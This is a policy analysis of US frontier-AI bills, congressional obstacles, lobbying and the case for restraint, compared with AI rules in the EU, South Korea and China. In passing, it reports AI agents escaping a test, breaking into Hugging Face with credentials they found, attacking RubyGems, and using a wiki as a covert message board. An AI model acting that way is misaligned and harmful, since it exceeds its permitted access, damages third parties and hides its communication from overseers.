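| November 2028 | Voters elect a new president |
| January 2029 | The new president takes office |

The full system would have about four months to operate before the change of president. A new president could not repeal it alone, but could appoint a Commerce Secretary who rarely used it.

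Eighteen months is also a long time in AI. Eighteen months before the Hugging Face break-in, Trump had just returned to office and Biden's reporting rule was still a proposal. But an earlier date in the bill would not necessarily bring results sooner. BIS took more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule under Biden, and SAFE would require an agency to hire evaluators, write safety standards and place staff in several companies.

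In the meantime, the emergency orders would be the main protection. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes them as targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For a year and a half, the Commerce Secretary would be able to halt a model without a federal standard to judge it by. Lutnick was in a similar position in June 2026, but SAFE would give a secretary a law written for the purpose. Its sponsors also promise due process for companies.

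### The other proposals

In September, Senate Republican leaders Thune and Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Klobuchar but had not published its text. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

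A duty of care leaves the details to courts, which decide after an accident whether a company was careful enough. This approach is flexible, but a company cannot know in advance what a court will expect and may find out only after a catastrophe.

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025) would have the Energy Department run a program to test advanced models and give Congress data for later rules. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, developers could not deploy a covered model without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

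Several members of Congress want a "kill switch" for AI systems. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a switch that only the companies would control. Either switch would help only if someone noticed the emergency, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening.

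At the most restrictive end, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Companies have also drafted legislation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A statute can have that effect if it replaces broad existing powers with narrower ones. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

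### Where a bill can stall

A bill usually has to get through a committee first, and several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. The House sent the July FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and to Science, which had just approved its own bill on CAISI. Hawley and Blumenthal's program would belong to the Energy Department, and the Lieu-Moran shutdown power would belong to Homeland Security. Other committees oversee those departments. The committees that oversee whichever agency gets the job gain influence over one of the country's most important industries, so members have a reason to hold out for their own version even when they agree on the substance.

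A committee chair can also decline to schedule a bill. Cruz cancelled a Senate Commerce Committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee was working hard on another, but it was unclear whether it could get bipartisan agreement. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not in the talks.

Once a bill clears committee, party leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on September 15 that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". House members can force a vote over a speaker's objection if 218 of them sign a petition, but members of the majority rarely defy their leaders by doing so. In the Senate, Thune was working on a bill himself but doubted that it would make any progress. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not see a solution ready for a vote.

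Bills also face the Senate's 60-vote rule, which lets any senator delay most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. Republicans have held 53 seats since January 2025, so a bill that all of them supported would still have needed seven Democrats. Preemption makes 60 votes especially hard to reach, because a bill loses Democrats if it includes preemption and Republicans if it doesn't. The only quick way around the rule is unanimous consent, under which a bill passes without a vote if no senator objects. Kennedy planned to try this on September 16 for his kill switch bill. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the session between the election and January.

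That forecast was plausible given the calendar. Members spend much of the autumn of an election year campaigning. When they return, they have to pass spending bills and the annual defense bill, which leaves leaders little time for a complicated subject that divides their own party. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, during a week of alarming warnings from the industry.

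The day before that lunch, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he called the concern about AI a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, publicly disagreed, but he is retiring. A Republican seeking reelection takes a risk by supporting a bill that the president has dismissed and may veto, and gains little if the bill fails.

### Broad support and concentrated money

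In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of American adults, including large majorities of both parties, said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. In December 2026, Transformer published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. These polls measure people's preferences, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people will change their vote over the issue.

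The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a large majority can lose to a small group. Suppose a safety law is worth $20 a year to each of 250 million adults, or $5 billion in total, and would cost five developers $400 million each, or $2 billion in total. The country would be better off with the law. But no voter will give up a day's work for $20, and a voter who does nothing gets the same benefit if others succeed. Each developer would come out ahead by spending anything up to $400 million to stop the law, and five companies can coordinate more easily than 250 million adults.

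Technology companies have lobbied against regulation before. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* notes that in an earlier Congress, two bills to regulate technology companies had broad bipartisan support but never got a vote after the industry spent $37 million lobbying against them. This does not prove that the lobbying stopped the bills, since congressional leaders may also have doubted that they had the votes. AI developers have since expanded their own lobbying. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2024.

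Election money is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In response, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started Public First, which supports candidates who want safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

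Democrats won control of Congress in November, but this is weak evidence of which committee spent its money more effectively, because both networks supported candidates from both parties. The threat of spending may matter more than the spending itself, since a member who knows that $100 million is available for the next race has a reason to stay quiet about AI. Transformer expects AI money in 2028 to far exceed what the committees spent in 2026.

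Olson's account doesn't fit the AI industry perfectly. The developers in his account all want to stop the law, but OpenAI has lobbied for mandatory national rules, and Schiff was glad in September that "the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). But OpenAI's president has helped to fund a committee that wants light rules. The companies probably have less influence on whether Congress acts than on the details, such as who sets the standard and whether state law survives. Few voters follow those details, and the companies can afford to have lawyers write them.

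On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that, at a minimum, the government must set binding standards, independent audits must be mandatory, and states must be free to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act meets only some of these demands because it has no binding federal standards.

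### The case for restraint

Many people who want Congress to hold back have reasons that would stand even if no company had ever hired a lobbyist.

Johnson gave the most common objection in September, when he said that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories, so if advanced AI determines who can defend a power grid or break into one, a country that slows down while its rival does not may end up less safe, however careful its own developers are.

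How much a law would reduce the American lead in AI depends on whether it delays releases or development. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a government review holds back each release by one month. If developers keep training their next models during the review, every model comes out a month late, so the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If the law instead stops development for a month three times a year, developers lose three months every year and their whole lead in two years.

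Johnson's argument is therefore weak against reporting duties and outside audits, and moderately strong against a slow licensing system. It is strongest against SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities, which could hold back American models for as long as the limits applied. The 1,300 employees who signed Pacing the Frontier seem to have recognized this problem, because they asked for an international effort.

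There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect, since no federal safety law has existed to measure. In the summer of 2026, government action kept Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks and delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two. Neither episode visibly changed the race, which hints that the effect may be small. Some safety rules would also protect the American lead. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up immediately, and the July FRONTIER Act would have made companies report such thefts.

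A second worry is that Congress would pass lasting rules based on today's limited knowledge. Nobody has a settled test for whether a frontier model is safe, and several duties in the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed depend on methods that researchers have yet to invent. A bad rule can last for decades, because repealing it takes the same majorities as passing it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in Trump's White House in 2025, has drafted a statute with this worry in mind. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require transparency from frontier developers, rely on the common law for accidents and give the country three years to learn before states added precautionary rules.

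Supporters of binding rules reply that Congress can leave the technical details to an agency, which can change them. The July FRONTIER Act did this, and Jacobs says SAFE can adapt as the technology changes. Delegation has become riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress would therefore have to say plainly what the agency may do. Delegation also gives more power to whoever is president. The worry about immature standards hardly applies to published safety frameworks, because CSIS sees an emerging consensus on them and most large developers already have one. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program would help produce the missing standards, whereas waiting three years might not.

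Regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a developer that spends $10 billion loses a thousandth of its budget and one that spends $100 million loses a tenth. Large companies may welcome that advantage, so their requests for rules deserve some suspicion. The July FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid this problem by covering only companies with very large research budgets. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored it, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it would apply to a "handful of companies" and not to startups. A threshold solves most of the problem, though not for a startup about to cross it. It also doesn't stop large companies from shaping the standard itself, and the reaction to Anthropic's draft shows that safety advocates worry about this as much as free-market critics do.

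The last argument is that the government already has enough law. Trump wrote in September that it has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Others would leave oversight to industry-led standards and the agencies that already know each industry. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this position with the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which gave CAISI a formal role. A hospital regulator probably does understand a medical AI system better than a new AI office would.

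Trump is right about the power, as the Fable 5 order showed. But Bullock objects that such improvised powers suit the task poorly and lack due process, and Anthropic's experience supports his objection. No sector agency is responsible for a general-purpose model that is still inside its developer's data center. California's suit against OpenAI will test how far old state laws reach, but it may take years, and a court can act only on harm or deception that has already occurred.

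Until testers know more, these arguments together make a good case against some parts of the bills, especially licensing and limits on growth. They make a much weaker case against requiring companies to report what goes wrong.

### What changes in January

All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce theirs and start again in committee. This won't set back the sponsors of SAFE, who have only a draft.

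Democrats will then control the schedule. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes light-touch regulation and any preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. In October, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) set out her six principles for governing frontier AI. In the House, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Committees under new leadership could also subpoena the unpublished testing framework, CAISI's unpublished reports and the audits that companies have promised the SI Force, without needing 60 Senate votes or the president's signature.

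Passing a law would still require support from both parties. Because Vice President Vance breaks ties, Democrats need at least 51 seats to control the Senate. With exactly 51, they would need nine Republicans to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto would take 16 Republican senators and two thirds of the House. Four Republican senators, Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy, have supported some kind of AI safety bill, but not the same one. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill.

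The best chance for supporters of the frontier AI bills may be to attach a modest measure to a bill that Trump needs, such as the defense bill or a spending bill. Supporters of preemption tried that in 2025 and failed. Incident reporting and money for CAISI would be easier to include than a licensing system, because members of both parties already support them and Trump would have to reject the whole bill to stop them.

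## AI safety law in the European Union, South Korea and China

By January 2027, when Trahan and Schiff can reintroduce their bills, frontier developers will have had binding duties in the European Union for 17 months. South Korea's AI law will be a year old, and China's first rules for chatbots will be more than three years old. Comparisons like these, which people usually have in mind when they call Washington slow, depend on which of at least three dates is used for each law: when a legislature adopts it, when companies must start to obey it, or when an authority first uses it to compel a company to do something. For the EU's AI Act, the third date came more than two years after the first.

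### What the EU requires of model developers

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft covered particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but had almost nothing on general-purpose models, since ChatGPT would not be released for another 19 months. Negotiators wrote most of the rules on models in 2023, and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

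The duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU began on August 2, 2025. These companies must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies that offer free open-weight models are normally exempt from the first two duties.

Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, whether or not their weights are open. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not dangerous. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the threshold.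 It must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

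### The code of practice

Words like "assess and reduce" are vague, so independent experts wrote a code of practice with advice from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta argued that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty.

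The safety chapter is more demanding than California's law, which largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. Under the code, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories are also generally expected to have outside evaluators examine the model.

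The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in fits the five-day category much better than any of California's four categories.

### The AI Office

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that it has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Either figure is about the number of people CAISI could have employed on its $15 million budget, so the EU has not avoided the shortage of specialists.

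The EU's AI Office now has more outside help. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, still thinks the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political backing.

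The larger difference from CAISI is legal power. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), the Act lets the Commission demand documents, test a model and require access to it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving misleading answers.

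Before the Commission orders any such measure, it normally holds a formal dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. The six companies in the White House accord also made promises under implicit government pressure, but American officials have no comparable way to make them binding.

European and American companies also know the procedure in advance. A regulation in force since August 10, 2026 covers how a developer must provide access and how it can see the Commission's file and answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic had no such procedure to rely on in June.

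### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained these powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It used that year for what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues", and it still prefers to start with them.

The first compulsory step came on August 24, when the AI Office sent developers formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, "EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices").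 More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission left out some developers with which it was already in close contact.

On September 11, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The same day, a European Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall them.

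The Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a safety incident"). OpenAI did file a European report on a separate incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to the same article. California's reporting rule failed on a similar point.

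In October it emerged that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents that the office found insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though a decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

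These would be the first formal cases under the rules on models, so no developer has yet paid a fine or lost access to the market under them.

### Does the Act cover an escaped test model?

The companies have a serious defense, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that the exemption plainly covers these incidents and that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports an anonymous Commission official's reply that the AI Office will not police testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

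The Commission's second argument, reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), is that the duties on advanced models start with the main training run and last until the developer retires the model. In the same article, legal researcher Gianmarco Gori sees no consensus and describes the Act as a product law built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market.

Scannell's reading seems stronger for the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The Commission's case is better for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public one day before an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face. The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for incidents in May and July, before its enforcement powers began, although the duties already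 applied.

Even if the Commission wins, a recall would not affect a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests requiring specific precautions, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

### The Digital Omnibus

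The Act's rules on models started on time, but most of its other major duties, which cover "high-risk" systems, did not. The National Law Review says these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
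|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to decide what engineers should measure. Those bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply with the requirements while the standards were still in draft.

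Governments were also late. Each member state had to set up authorities to supervise high-risk systems and name a single contact point by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The third reason was political. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration was also attacking EU technology rules as a burden on American companies. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the official aims as reducing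 the regulatory burden and fixing acknowledged problems in carrying out the Act.

It is hard to say which reason mattered most. The missing standards would have justified some delay even if no company had complained, but they don't explain why the EU published the final text only nine days before the first deadline it moved. Companies that took the original date seriously had already paid to prepare for it, and they now have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

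The Omnibus also strengthened parts of the AI Act. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026, and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on January 22, 2026. It merged 19 bills, the earliest from May 2024. Much of the law supports the AI industry, including its data centers, research and training. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and to take precautions with "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending.

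The law's frontier safety rules apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government added conditions on how advanced a system is and how widely it could affect people. When the law took effect in January, officials said they knew of no model that met all the conditions, so the safety duty may not have applied to any operator.

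The maximum fine under the Korean law is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first could come in late January 2027 at the earliest. A frontier developer that saves more than $20,000 by neglecting a safety duty would still gain financially, even if inspectors caught it every time.

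The law gives the ministry a right to information and establishes a legal basis for Korea's AI safety institute. These provisions may prove more useful than the fine.

### China's registration system

China moved fastest. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on August 15 that year. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. No European, Korean or American law in force requires such approval before release.

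Most of the review concerns what a model says. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Under the standard, developers should test a model on at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Other risks on the list, such as discrimination, privacy violations and trade secret theft, would be familiar to a European regulator.

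Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible, and others sit in a file's hidden data so that platforms can detect them. In the first stage of a 2025 enforcement campaign, Chinese authorities removed or otherwise acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that had skipped registration.

The rules have much less on weapons, hacking or loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers those dangers, more extensively since a revision in September 2025, but it is guidance without penalties. The generative AI rules also exempt research and any service that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a prototype for internal use, like the one at OpenAI.

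China already has a regulator that can keep a model off the market. It could turn registration into a frontier safety review mainly by adding tests for dangerous abilities, whereas the United States would have to create both the tests and the legal power to block a model. Americans who warn of losing the race to China usually understate how much regulation Chinese developers face, although the rules mostly protect the Communist Party from unwelcome speech.

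Britain and Japan have chosen lighter regulation. Britain relies on existing regulators and on voluntary testing by UK AISI, and its government has delayed the binding rules it promised in 2024 for the most powerful models. Japan's AI law of May 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with the government and has no fines.

### How long each step took

The months in the table are calendar months counted from the first formal proposal. California's count starts with SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and later vetoed. The count for a federal statute starts with the licensing framework that Hawley and Blumenthal published in September 2023. The count for Biden's order starts in July 2023, when the White House said it was preparing the order.

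| | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to binding duty | Duty to first compulsory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on models | 38 months (to June 2024) | 14 months (to August 2025) | 12 months (information requests, August 2026) |
| South Korea | 7 months (to December 2024) | 13 months (to January 2026) | At least 12 months for fines (January 2027) |
| California | 19 months (to September 2025) | 4 months (to January 2026) | None known after 11 months |
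| US federal statute | 39 months so far | None | None |
| US, Biden's order | 3 months (to October 2023) | 3 months (to January 2024) | Less than a month (mandatory survey, January 2024) |

The figures in the first column depend heavily on the starting date. South Korean lawmakers began introducing AI bills in July 2020, but those lapsed when the previous assembly ended. Adoption took 53 months if counted from July 2020. The EU's figure falls to about 12 months if the count starts in June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its version of the rules on models.

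By any of these measures, Congress is slow to legislate. It has now taken a month longer than the EU needed for the whole AI Act, which covers far more than frontier models, and it still hasn't passed a law. California needed half as long, even with a veto.

The US government has used its existing powers promptly. BIS sent its compulsory survey to frontier developers 31 months before the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests. In June 2026 a single letter from the commerce secretary took two models offline worldwide in less than five hours, while the EU has so far only mentioned a recall. The EU also relied on an older law when it wanted to act quickly, opening an investigation into xAI's Grok in January 2026 under its rules for online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

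The American measures did not last. BIS never turned its survey into regular reports, and Commerce withdrew the export order after 18 days. The EU's requirements for AI models took much longer to arrive, but they remained in place after a package of amendments meant to lighten the Act. A developer planning its next two years can be fairly sure that it will have to answer to the AI Office, but it can only guess what Commerce will require.

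### Was it a mistake to go first?

Americans who favor waiting can point to the Omnibus, in which the EU had to postpone deadlines it had set for rules that nobody could yet apply. They can also argue that a country that waits can copy what worked elsewhere.

That is a good argument about the high-risk rules, which tried to regulate hundreds of uses across 27 countries with standards that did not exist. It is weaker for the rules on frontier models. They cover a small number of companies, one office enforces them, and the Omnibus did not change their dates. Most of the companies also signed a code that sets out what to do. A narrow American law on frontier models would resemble these rules more than the failed high-risk rules.

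The frontier rules are also flawed, because of their exemption for testing. Congress would probably have made the same mistake in 2023, when hardly anyone was thinking about agents that break out of a test and attack another company. Waiting helped the US here, because the SAFE draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally. But the US benefits from waiting only if it eventually passes a law, and the EU can also change its rules as it learns. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months.

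### Rules for other people's companies

The other reply is that Europe's choice was easier. Most frontier developers are American, so if the AI Act delays a model or drives a company out of the EU, European customers lose access to a product, but few European developers lose a competitive lead. By contrast, a bad American law could slow almost every leading company at once.

European governments with an AI developer to protect behaved much as Washington does. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on the most capable models with self-regulation. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, both of which hoped to compete with American companies.

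An American law is also more valuable because the laboratories, the data centers and most of the engineers are in the United States. American inspectors could visit a test like the one in July, and American courts could enforce an order to stop it. Other countries cannot easily do this for the US government. The EU's strongest means of enforcement is restricting access to its market, which gives it little leverage over a model that a company never sells.

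An American law would also burden companies less now than it would have in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already write safety frameworks, assess risks and report incidents for the EU, and a federal law that accepted the same documents would add little work. American users already benefit from the precautions that companies take for Europe, so someone who favors restraint could argue that a federal law is unnecessary. But relying on those precautions leaves the EU's AI Office to decide what they are and to read the incident reports first.
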